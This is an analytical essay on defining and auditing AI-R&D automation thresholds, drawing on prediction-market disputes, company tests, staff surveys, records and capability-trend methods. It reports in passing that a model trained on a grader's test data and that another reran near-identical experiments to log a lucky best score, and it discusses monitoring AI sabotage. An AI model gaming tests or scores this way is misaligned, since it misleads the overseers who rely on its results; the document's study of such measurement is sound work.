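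Whether an AI had "won gold" at the International Math Olympiad (IMO) depended on which prediction market one had bet in. Two of the real-money markets, Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* and Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, tied the answer to outside projects. One was the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal from researchers who wanted an AI to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The other was the AIMO Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets set up. A third market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, grew out of a public disagreement between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who put the chance below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk writer who put it above 16%. A fourth, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, had its own rules, which required the AI to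 work within the students' time limits and without internet access, and allowed proofs in either Lean or ordinary language.

| Market | Who had to confirm | Would Google's certified score count? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | The Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | Only if they vouched for it |
| Polymarket | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize | Only if one of them showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize |
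| Manifold, Christiano and Yudkowsky | Either man | Yes, once one of them acknowledged it |
| Manifold, 2025 contest | "Reliable publications", within a month | Apparently yes |

Neither outside project could confirm the result. The AIMO Prize is for performance in a competition that its organisers approve, not at the IMO. The Grand Challenge had never settled its formal rules, and one participant in the Lean community's chat called it "sort of dead". Another suggested relaxing the conditions, since the IMO had verified Google's answers anyway. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, objected that nobody can waive agreed criteria after the event. Kevin Buzzard, one of the mathematicians behind the challenge, confirmed that they had "absolutely" intended to require Lean and open-source methods. In the last trades on Polymarket, "No" shares sold for 99.9 cents.

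Yudkowsky anticipated this problem when he made his prediction. He called the open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast as one about whether the capability would exist. Polymarket reused the old wording in *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, which opened in November 2025, even though that wording had first caused confusion four months earlier. After official graders gave two Chinese companies' systems perfect scores in July 2026, the market still showed a 15% chance of Yes. Only about $10,000 had been traded, so the price is weak evidence of what most people would conclude.

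The market's title and its source concerned different things. A better rule would have been: "Any AI system, open-source or not, counts if it answers this year's paper within the students' time limits and IMO coordinators grade its answers at or above the gold cut-off."

A drafter can find mismatches between a threshold's wording and its purpose by inventing one event that meets only the wording and another that meets only the purpose. Google DeepMind's automation level applies once a model can do all the work of "any" team that improves AI. A model that replaced a three-person team formatting data might meet that wording, even though that would not be alarming. A model that did nearly all the work of every team might not meet it if people still approved the results. Google DeepMind could instead write "every team that chooses its own experiments" and add that human approval alone does not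 count as doing the work.

Some mismatches will still occur, so a threshold should also state its purpose. Whoever interprets the threshold can then use the purpose to choose between two readings of an unclear phrase. The purpose should not override a clear phrase, or the company could always appeal to the spirit of its own rules.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Question writers mostly avoid causal claims, and none of these disputes was about whether AI had caused a speedup. The nearest equivalent is contamination, because a high score shows that a model can do mathematics only if it worked out the answers rather than having seen them in training.

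In early 2025, traders in the Christiano–Yudkowsky market disagreed about whether a new OpenAI model could win the bet by solving the previous year's paper. One said it could, if OpenAI confirmed the model had never seen the problems. Another pointed to the words "made before the IMO". Christiano agreed with the second trader and said he would judge on the 2025 contest alone. This was a neat solution because it replaced a claim about causes with a date, and a model made before anyone publishes the problems can hardly have memorised the answers.

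The "weakly general AI" question has no such protection. Its SAT test requires that the model's training data contain fewer than ten SAT papers. Companies seldom reveal their training data, so an outsider would have to take the developer's word that the limit was met. Requiring an exam written after training ended would have served the same purpose.

Adding a date cannot fix Anthropic's phrase "substantially attributable", because the possible causes all occur at the same time. The drafter can still decide who has to prove the cause. The clause might read: "The company treats a doubling as caused by AI unless a reviewer with access to its computing and staffing records finds that other causes account for most of it." A lack of proof would then no longer favour the company.

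### Judges with a stake

In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal. The market resolved to Yes, although the two governments had not confirmed any deal. When users challenged this, a large holder of UMA tokens cast a substantial number of Yes votes, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Many traders suspected manipulation. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reports that Polymarket admitted the market had resolved too soon, but denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds.

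The wording was partly to blame, since "agree" could mean signing a text or just stating a willingness to. Requiring a signed text published by both governments would have left far less room for dispute. A determined voter with enough tokens could still have swung the vote, and to prevent that Polymarket needed a rule against voting on questions one has bet on.

Such a rule can exclude the people who know the most. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports that a UMA voter known as Scout admitted he regularly voted on markets in which he held a position. He said the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, and it applies to AI companies too. The people who know most about a company's research usually work there, and many own shares in it. One answer is to let the insiders give evidence and have somebody else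 rule.

The opposite approach is to let people with a stake in the outcome judge in public. Christiano's ruling on the 2025 contest favoured his own side, but Yudkowsky was free to object, and traders accepted it. Another Manifold creator, who ran the market *An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech*, promised to follow whatever the *Forbes* columnist Rob Toews decided about Toews's own prediction that this would happen. The market resolved to No, so either Toews ruled against himself or the creator broke his promise. Reputation seems to be enough to keep judges fair when little is at stake, but it is harder to rely on when a ruling could halt a company's main product.

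Vague or absent judges also cause problems. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, which left traders to discuss whose criteria to borrow. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among "industry experts". One trader refused to bet, saying that such experts are biased and that the rules did not define what they would be agreeing about.

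In Anthropic's policy, the pace threshold is met if the company "determines" that it is. Following these cases, a drafter would instead give that decision to named people who neither work for the company nor own shares in it, and would name substitutes in case they leave. These people would have 30 days to rule, and the threshold would count as crossed if they missed the deadline.

### Where the comparison fails

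A platform can end a question without deciding the answer. Metaculus declares it ambiguous, Manifold cancels it, and Kalshi pays out at the last price. Manifold closed a sweepstakes version of the Christiano–Yudkowsky market, and a commenter there explained that the criteria were "not really good enough" for one. Nobody can annul a threshold this way. While people argue about whether a company has crossed it, the company either carries on as before or takes precautions, and either choice amounts to a provisional ruling. The text therefore has to specify what happens in the meantime. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this by treating the threshold as crossed if the company was unsure.

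The evidence in a dispute on a forecasting platform is usually public. Everybody who argued about whether Zelenskyy's jacket was part of a suit could see the same photographs, and thousands of people on each side stood to make money by finding more. An AI company holds most of the evidence about how fast its own research is moving, and few people outside it are paid to argue that it has crossed a threshold. Threshold definitions therefore need to come with a list of the records that the company must hand over.

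Traders can occasionally influence the event they are betting on. Polymarket runs five-minute contracts on the price of bitcoin. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University examined about 16,000 of these contracts and found bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the final seconds. They estimated that this moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones. The manipulation worked because the contract depended on the price at a single moment, and an average over a longer period would have cost more to manipulate. A threshold that depends on one model's score on one day has the same weakness.

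Polymarket itself was in a position closer to an AI company's. Its users bet more than $59 million on whether it would launch its US platform before the end of 2025. In November it let in a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether this made the platform "live", according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). Polymarket could have ended the argument at any time by opening to everyone. An AI company similarly controls every date and release its threshold depends on.

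An AI company can rewrite its own threshold. Traders would be furious if a forecasting platform changed a question's criteria after they had bet, but Anthropic changed the baseline of its pace test twice between February and July 2026, while its models were approaching the threshold. Some changes were improvements, and a ban on all amendments would lock in mistakes. For most purposes, it would be enough to require the company to apply the old wording alongside the new one for a year and publish both verdicts.

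## Evidence from tests, staff surveys and company records

A company can judge whether its models could do its researchers' work by giving the models research tasks, asking the researchers, or checking its records of how the work got done. This evidence mostly concerns the ability part of a threshold, such as Anthropic's condition that its models could replace all its research staff. It is less informative about the pace of progress, but some of it is a leading indicator, meaning that it changes before progress speeds up.

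### Tasks scored in human hours

Until early 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on research tasks that a computer could score, with pass marks based on how long the work would take a person. In one task, the model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make that code run as fast as possible without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, so a model that exceeds that speedup has done work that would take a person most of a day.

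Anthropic used these tasks to rule out that a model could replace a researcher. A model that can't speed up a small training script can't replace someone whose job includes many harder things. Passing the tasks doesn't show that a model can do the job, because somebody else chose the goal and the scoring, and choosing them is a large part of what makes research difficult.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares the model with Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, two months after releasing Opus 4.6.

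| Task | Human equivalent | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code for AI chips | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours | 190× | 399× |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | Over 4× = 4–8 hours | 34× | 52× |
| Forecast a time series (error, so lower is better) | Under 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot (score) | Over 12 = 4 hours | 21.0 | 30.9 |
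| Write a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine (complex tests passed) | 90% = 40 hours | 66% | 77% |

Mythos Preview passed every mark of eight hours or less and two of the three forty-hour marks. Its 52-fold training speed-up is hard to convert into human time because the scale stops at fourfold. The speed-up could equal a week of skilled work or something no person would have managed.

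A test that every new model passes is saturated and can no longer show that a model falls short. Anthropic kept publishing scores from its saturated tests so that readers could compare models, but did not use them in its determination on Mythos Preview. It also had a second suite, made of scaled-down versions of its researchers' past projects. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the suite's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 and Mythos Preview 0.65, so the suite could not rule this out for either model.

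Mythos Preview missed the forty-hour mark on the compiler task, but this is weak evidence that it can't do AI research well, because a model could be an excellent AI researcher and a mediocre writer of compilers.

Evidence that a model lacks a capability depends on the model failing tests, and a model can fail because of how it was tested. On the chip-code task, Opus 4.6 reached 190× with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software through which a model uses its tools), which fell short of the eight-hour mark. With an experimental scaffold it reached 427×, well past the forty-hour mark. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could normally work with, and had to rerun the tests on Opus 4.6. An auditor should ask how hard the company tried to make the model succeed before accepting a failure as evidence.

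Cheating can also make scores too high. In one task, Mythos Preview trained on the grader's test data. Anthropic excluded the runs in which it found cheating.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider tests like these fairly easy to run. The main costs are designing the tasks, computing time, and engineers' time to try different scaffolds. Comparing models with people costs much more because it requires recruiting skilled researchers and paying them to do the same tasks, possibly for a week each. Chan and colleagues also warn that published problems leak into training data and that companies may leave out weak results.

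Testing a model on an unpublished problem avoids the leak. An outside group that Anthropic does not name gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem that depended on five insights. The model rediscovered four, and Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find, test and implement those insights. Mythos Preview missed the fifth because it lacked judgement about the quality of its ideas, drew overconfident conclusions and had a tight time limit.

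This was better evidence than the saturated suite, but it is hard to tell whether it overstates or understates what AI can do. More time might have raised the score, but the problem was well defined and gave quick feedback, which the testers thought made it unusually suitable for AI.

Newer tests try to measure judgement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic chose 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. The improvement is informative, but Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% does not show that the model has better judgement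 than they do.

Anthropic also had a team of agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and recovered roughly 23% of the performance that weak supervision loses. The agents recovered 97%, using a combined 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

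Harder tests may not stay useful for long either. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems' scores rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, about the longest its tests could measure.

A threshold that relies on a test therefore needs a rule for when the test stops working. The rule could read: "Once two successive models pass the test, the company has 90 days to introduce a harder one that its best model fails. If it has not done so by then, it may not cite tests as evidence that the threshold has not been crossed."

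### Asking the people who use the model

Anthropic turned to a staff survey once most of its tests had saturated. For Opus 4.6, it asked 16 technical employees whether there was a more than 50% chance that the model, with better scaffolding and tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that none of them believed the model met this bar. They said that Opus 4.6 could not manage itself through a vague week-long task and did not know enough about the company to set priorities.

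Staff see the kind of work that tests leave out, and a survey takes only a few minutes of each person's time. However, staff's answers depend heavily on how the company asks, and this survey had several problems, which METR describes in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The survey therefore could not have detected a 45% chance of being able to replace junior researchers within three months, even though such a chance would be alarming.

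Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic messaged those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. Still, people may feel pushed towards the reassuring answer when a colleague asks them to explain the other one. Anthropic did not follow up with employees who gave the reassuring answer at first, so any of them who had misread the question had no similar prompt to reconsider.

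One of the five never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

The questionnaire also began with a statement that it was a main input for ruling the company's threshold in or out, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought both could encourage low answers. It also doubted that staff can judge AI's effect on their own work, partly because of its randomized trials with software developers. The same 16 people's estimates of how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them ranged from 30% to 700%.

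Even with a perfect questionnaire, a survey of 16 people can miss a minority view. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model met the bar, a random sample of 16 would include none of them with probability 0.9^16, or about 19%.

METR's most important objection was to asking whether a model could completely replace a person. An AI could run all the experiments, write all the code and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. That could speed up progress enormously without completely replacing anyone. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

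METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. It wrote the second on the assumption that Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer and add that the question had specified only "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. METR also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, details of how long each person had used the model, and either an option for "very unlikely" (below 1%) or a space for any percentage.

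By then, Anthropic had already surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, but this time it published them without doing so. That was an improvement, although the sample was only two people larger than before.

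Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, but the two staff surveys gave similar results. Five of 16 people gave something other than the lowest answer about Opus 4.6, and about five of 18 gave a worrying answer about Mythos Preview. The samples are too small to prove anything. One possible reason for the similar results is that the entry-level job changes as models take over parts of it.

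A more useful survey would ask about events, with questions such as "Of the last five tasks you would have given a new junior researcher, how many did the model finish without your stepping in?" Staff could still misremember, but an auditor could check some of the answers against the records of those sessions.

Anthropic's determination on Mythos Preview rested mainly on a judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of applying the policy. After talking to staff and watching how they worked, the officer concluded that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this conclusion was hard to make clear to outsiders.

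Some published sessions show the model failing to help. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, some after asking it to check its facts. In another, the model gave two confident and contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's software behaves, when it could have found out with a single test. In a third, it ran about 160 more experiments, many on identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best.

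A researcher who regularly failed in these ways would soon lose their job. But Anthropic found the examples by searching reports of problems, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. To estimate their rate, Anthropic would need to have someone grade a hundred randomly chosen sessions.

### What a company's records can show

Tests and surveys have to be set up, but a company already produces much of the evidence in the course of its work. Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, propose fourteen metrics. Some are tests and surveys like those above, and the rest come from records of how researchers spend their time, where money and computing power go, and how well people keep control of what AI produces.

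The metric for researchers' time uses software that automatically logs how long each person spends on each activity. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and five hours reviewing it. With AI, she spends five hours writing and 15 reviewing. AI has saved her five hours a week, but counting only the time spent writing code would give a saving of 15. Time logs therefore show where the bottleneck has moved. They also raise privacy problems, and they don't measure whether the hours produced anything useful.

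The capital share of research spending is the percentage that goes on computing power, with the rest going mostly on people. This share should rise if agents take over work from staff, but it can also rise without any automation. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on people has a capital share of 75%. Spending another $2 billion on computing would raise the share to 83%, whether the money went on running agents or on a bigger training run that automated nothing.

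Chan and colleagues' metric for how computing power is distributed helps separate the two cases, because agents doing research use inference, the computing used to run finished models. The company would have to label its internal jobs by purpose, and an auditor would have to check some of the labels. Total spending is easier to check because chip suppliers and cloud companies send invoices.

The number of researchers is also easy to collect, and a fall would suggest that AI is replacing them. But the number would rise if a company used its savings to hire more researchers, even if AI had taken over most of their old work.

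A company needs to measure oversight separately from research speed, because it can lose track of its AI's research without getting any faster. The simplest measure is a permission list, which sets out what AI systems may do without a person's approval. The company can also survey staff on how much AI was involved in each high-stakes decision, such as starting a training run, and keep a log of incidents in which AI sabotaged an experiment or hid its misbehaviour. To test its monitors, it can tell a model to attempt sabotage in a sealed copy of the company's systems and count how often the monitors detect it.

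The most direct measure is the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how carefully people reviewed it. Chan and colleagues rate this as the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. The company must record how much review each piece of code or analysis received, then wait for defects to appear. If defects rise while AI is making more of the important decisions, that is much more worrying than either trend alone.

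Some of these records are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report these confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets, but the totals would not show whether a particular company had crossed its threshold.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) object in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that these metrics lag behind automation and that nobody has specified what value would be too high. They are right that nobody has set limits, but only some of the metrics lag. Spending, staff numbers and defects change only once a company has changed how it works, but a model can pass a research test well before anyone puts it to use.

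Bodkin and colleagues do attach a limit to their own proposal. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could. If a tenth of the work would fail, a trial of 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9^22). Bodkin and colleagues estimate that the trial would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, which is little for a frontier company. A failed audit would show that oversight had weakened, which an ordinary speed-up might never reveal, but it would not measure the pace of research.

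### The figures companies have published

Companies began to publish more of their records in 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May. Before February 2025, the share had been in the low single digits. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

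The company has also estimated how much of its research and engineering Claude does, using the automation scale from Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. More than 90% of the work is rated "AI collaborates" or higher.

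This scale is closer to Anthropic's ability threshold than the share of code is, because it covers the whole job, but it doesn't convert directly into a speed-up. If the 26% had previously taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, the speed-up from that part alone would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. Supervising Claude takes time, which lowers the figure, but Claude's help with the rest of the work raises it. The rating also depends on who assigns it, so an auditor would want a second person to rate a sample of tasks independently.

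The 90% figure is also hard to combine with older figures to show a trend. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic (2025) found that staff used Claude in 60% of their work, but that number counts any use at all, while the 90% figure describes the model's role.

According to OpenAI's figures from September, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June the ratio had been below one. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

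eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that the first figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents add the equivalent of three researchers for each human one, which would come close to OpenAI's High threshold of one good engineer each. An agent may spend eight hours on something a person would do in one, or on something nobody needed. The High threshold also refers to every researcher, but use is very uneven, and an average can hide many people who get little help.

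OpenAI based its claim to have an automated research intern on its own measurements. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose from January to July. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This level of help fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which allows for human direction, but the agents were far from working as independent researchers. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what they produced.

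The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI added that it also had much more computing power than in 2025. Researchers also now post fewer requests in an internal technical support channel, and one support team has stopped holding office hours. Nobody designed the channel or the office hours to measure automation, which makes this evidence more believable in a way, but it covers only troubleshooting.

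### Why the share of code is a poor proxy for speed

The share of code that AI writes gets the most attention, probably because it is a single large number. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report 75% or more, but they may have sped up by very different amounts.

Anthropic's figures show that output is only loosely connected to research speed. In spring 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code, engineers merged eight times as much code as before, and staff in one poll thought they produced about four times as much work. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic still denied in its August risk report that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

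One reason is that writing code is only part of the job. Another is that people do more of a task when it takes less effort. In April, Claude produced over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them without AI, so they did not save the company four years of work. There is also more code to review. Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

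The share can also rise only from 80% to 100%, while research could still become ten times faster or not speed up at all. It also depends on what counts as Claude's code, including whether to count lines that Claude drafted and a person edited. The Decoder's headline put the share above 90%, while the article itself gave 80% for production code. The difference matters because, if engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, a share of 80% means that each still personally writes about 1.6 times as many lines as before (8 × 0.2), while a share of 90% means about 0.8 times as many.

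### Choosing between the indicators

The figures that are easiest to audit tend to be the least directly related to what the thresholds describe, so a drafter will usually need at least one that is easy to audit and at least one that is more directly related. The ratings below are rough judgements. Lead time is how long before a doubling in the pace of progress an indicator would change.

| Indicator | Lead time | Ease of audit | Closeness to the threshold |
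|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out tasks | Long, until models pass them | High, since outsiders can rerun them | Low; only a failure is informative |
| Unpublished research problems | Long | Medium; the testers must keep the problem secret | Medium for ability, low for pace |
| Staff survey on replacing researchers | Some months | Medium, with the questionnaire and raw answers | High for ability if well worded, low for pace |
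| Share of work AI "leads" | Short | Medium, if a second person rates a sample | High for ability, medium for pace |
| Share of code AI writes | Long, but it soon nears its ceiling | High, once someone defines authorship | Low |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | Short | High, from usage logs | Low |
| Human interventions per successful task | Short | Medium, with access to sessions | Medium for ability |
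| Researchers' time allocation | Short | Low, because of privacy | Medium |
| Capital share of spending | Little or none | High, from invoices | Low |
| Computing power used for internal inference | Short | Medium, if jobs carry reliable labels | Low to medium |
| AI permission lists | Some, as permission comes before use | High on paper, lower in practice | Low for pace, high for oversight |
| Defects by level of review | None | Low | None for pace, very high for oversight |

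## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

Company records can show how the work has changed, but a pace test also needs a scale for progress. AI capability has no fixed unit like the kilometre, so "twice as fast" is not as clear for AI as it is for a car. Suppose three models, released six months apart, score 80%, 90% and 95% on a benchmark. Measured in percentage points, progress has halved, from ten points to five. Measured by error rate, it has been steady, because each model makes half as many mistakes as the one before. Both measures are valid, so someone has to choose which one the pace test will use.

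Researchers usually prefer a scale on which past progress forms a straight line, because a change of pace then shows up as a bend. The straight line doesn't prove that ten points this year represent as much progress as ten points three years ago. Measuring progress by how many months the old trend would have needed to reach today's score doesn't avoid this problem, because it means extending the trend beyond what was observed, which again requires a scale.

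### Combining many benchmarks into one score

A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The statistical method, item response theory, comes from school exams, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and predicts the model's score as

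score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. With a = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Models need not all take the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap to link them.

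The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, but changing them doesn't affect the ratio of two slopes. The assumed S-shaped curve matters more, because another curve could rank the models in the same order but space them differently, which might make a bend in the trend sharper or remove it.

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that the highest score rose by 6 points a year before September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards. The change coincided with the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Individual scores are less certain than the trend. The 90% range for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, is 133 to 138, and the highest score takes about four months to rise by those 5 points at the newer pace.

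Whether AI progress appears to have sped up also depends on the kind of work a benchmark tests. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four metrics and found none in one of them, which was built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions.

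### Where the trend bends

Anthropic made its own version of Epoch's index to assess Mythos Preview, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It kept only the best-scoring configuration of each Anthropic model and dropped any model that did not set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines to the remaining scores over time, one before and one after a chosen date called the breakpoint. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means the index rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

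Suppose a company's record-setting models score 100, 106, 112, 119 and 125 at months 0, 6, 12, 18 and 20. The simplest way to get the slope of each segment is to draw a line from its first point to its last.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a month | Later slope, points a month | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 6 / 6 = 1.00 | 19 / 14 = 1.36 | 1.4 |
| Month 12 | 12 / 12 = 1.00 | 13 / 8 = 1.63 | 1.6 |
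| Month 18 | 19 / 18 = 1.06 | 6 / 2 = 3.00 | 2.8 |

If the threshold is a doubling, the company has crossed it only with the last of the three breakpoints. That breakpoint also makes the ratio most sensitive to scoring errors, because the later slope depends on a single gain over two months. If the last model's true score were 123, the ratio would be 1.9, and if it were 127, the ratio would be 3.8. With the breakpoint at month 6, the same errors would only move the ratio between 1.2 and 1.5.

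Anthropic's real result had the same problem. Anthropic tried the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios of later to earlier slope from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The two earlier slopes are almost identical, so nearly all the difference between the ratios comes from the later slope, which in the second case covers just two months.

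Anthropic also tested whether the ratio held up when it removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. To check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears, it refitted the index for each earlier release using only the data available at the time. Anthropic described the ratio as relatively stable when it removed data, but concluded that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the dataset and method. The direction of the bend was more certain than its size, which is a problem for a threshold that depends on whether the size is above or below two.

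Part of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of hard benchmarks. Most benchmarks in Anthropic's dataset are below Mythos Preview's level. In the formula above, with a = 1, a model four units above a benchmark scores 98.2% and a model five units above it scores 99.3%. A few badly worded questions could hide that difference, so an easy benchmark is almost useless for measuring how good a very strong model is. This problem is likely to get worse, because the models that matter most for a threshold have the fewest suitable tests.

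The slope ratio excludes models that don't set a record, so a company could follow one exceptional model with several ordinary ones without changing the ratio. Nine days after Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about one point above it. Opus 4.7 did not affect the ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview. The rule makes sense for tracking the frontier, but a reviewer should also check where the excluded models would have fallen relative to the trend line.

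Later estimates were mostly below the top of Anthropic's original range. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a model in its smaller Haiku line. METR estimated 1.9 times in November, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

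The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding models that Anthropic uses internally and has not released. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether unreleased models count. These models probably should count, since they can speed up research without being released, but outsiders cannot reproduce a number that includes them.

An apparent bend in the trend may also be a jump. If a company starts training a much larger kind of model, its scores could rise once and then continue at the old pace. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit this explanation fairly well. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. On that reading, the pace of progress has increased but not doubled. Only further models can settle the question,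 because a jump followed by the old pace looks the same as a permanently steeper line until a few more points come in.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of breakpoint. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, responds to METR's findings by looking at each company's best models separately. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company has doubled its pace once, and the industry as a whole has not sped up fourfold. Anthropic's recent pace therefore looks dramatic compared with its own past, but much less so compared with OpenAI's pace since 2024. This may be why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

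### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon measures AI models on a scale of human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the measure, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length from METR's set, not that it works for that long or can do any job that takes a person five hours.

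If horizons go from one hour to two, four and eight at equal intervals, each step adds more hours than the last, but the doubling time stays the same. METR measures progress in doublings, so a speed-up means a shorter doubling time. Its original estimate was seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the doubling time fell to about three and a half months, or growth of roughly ten times a year, in an update covering models from 2024 and 2025.

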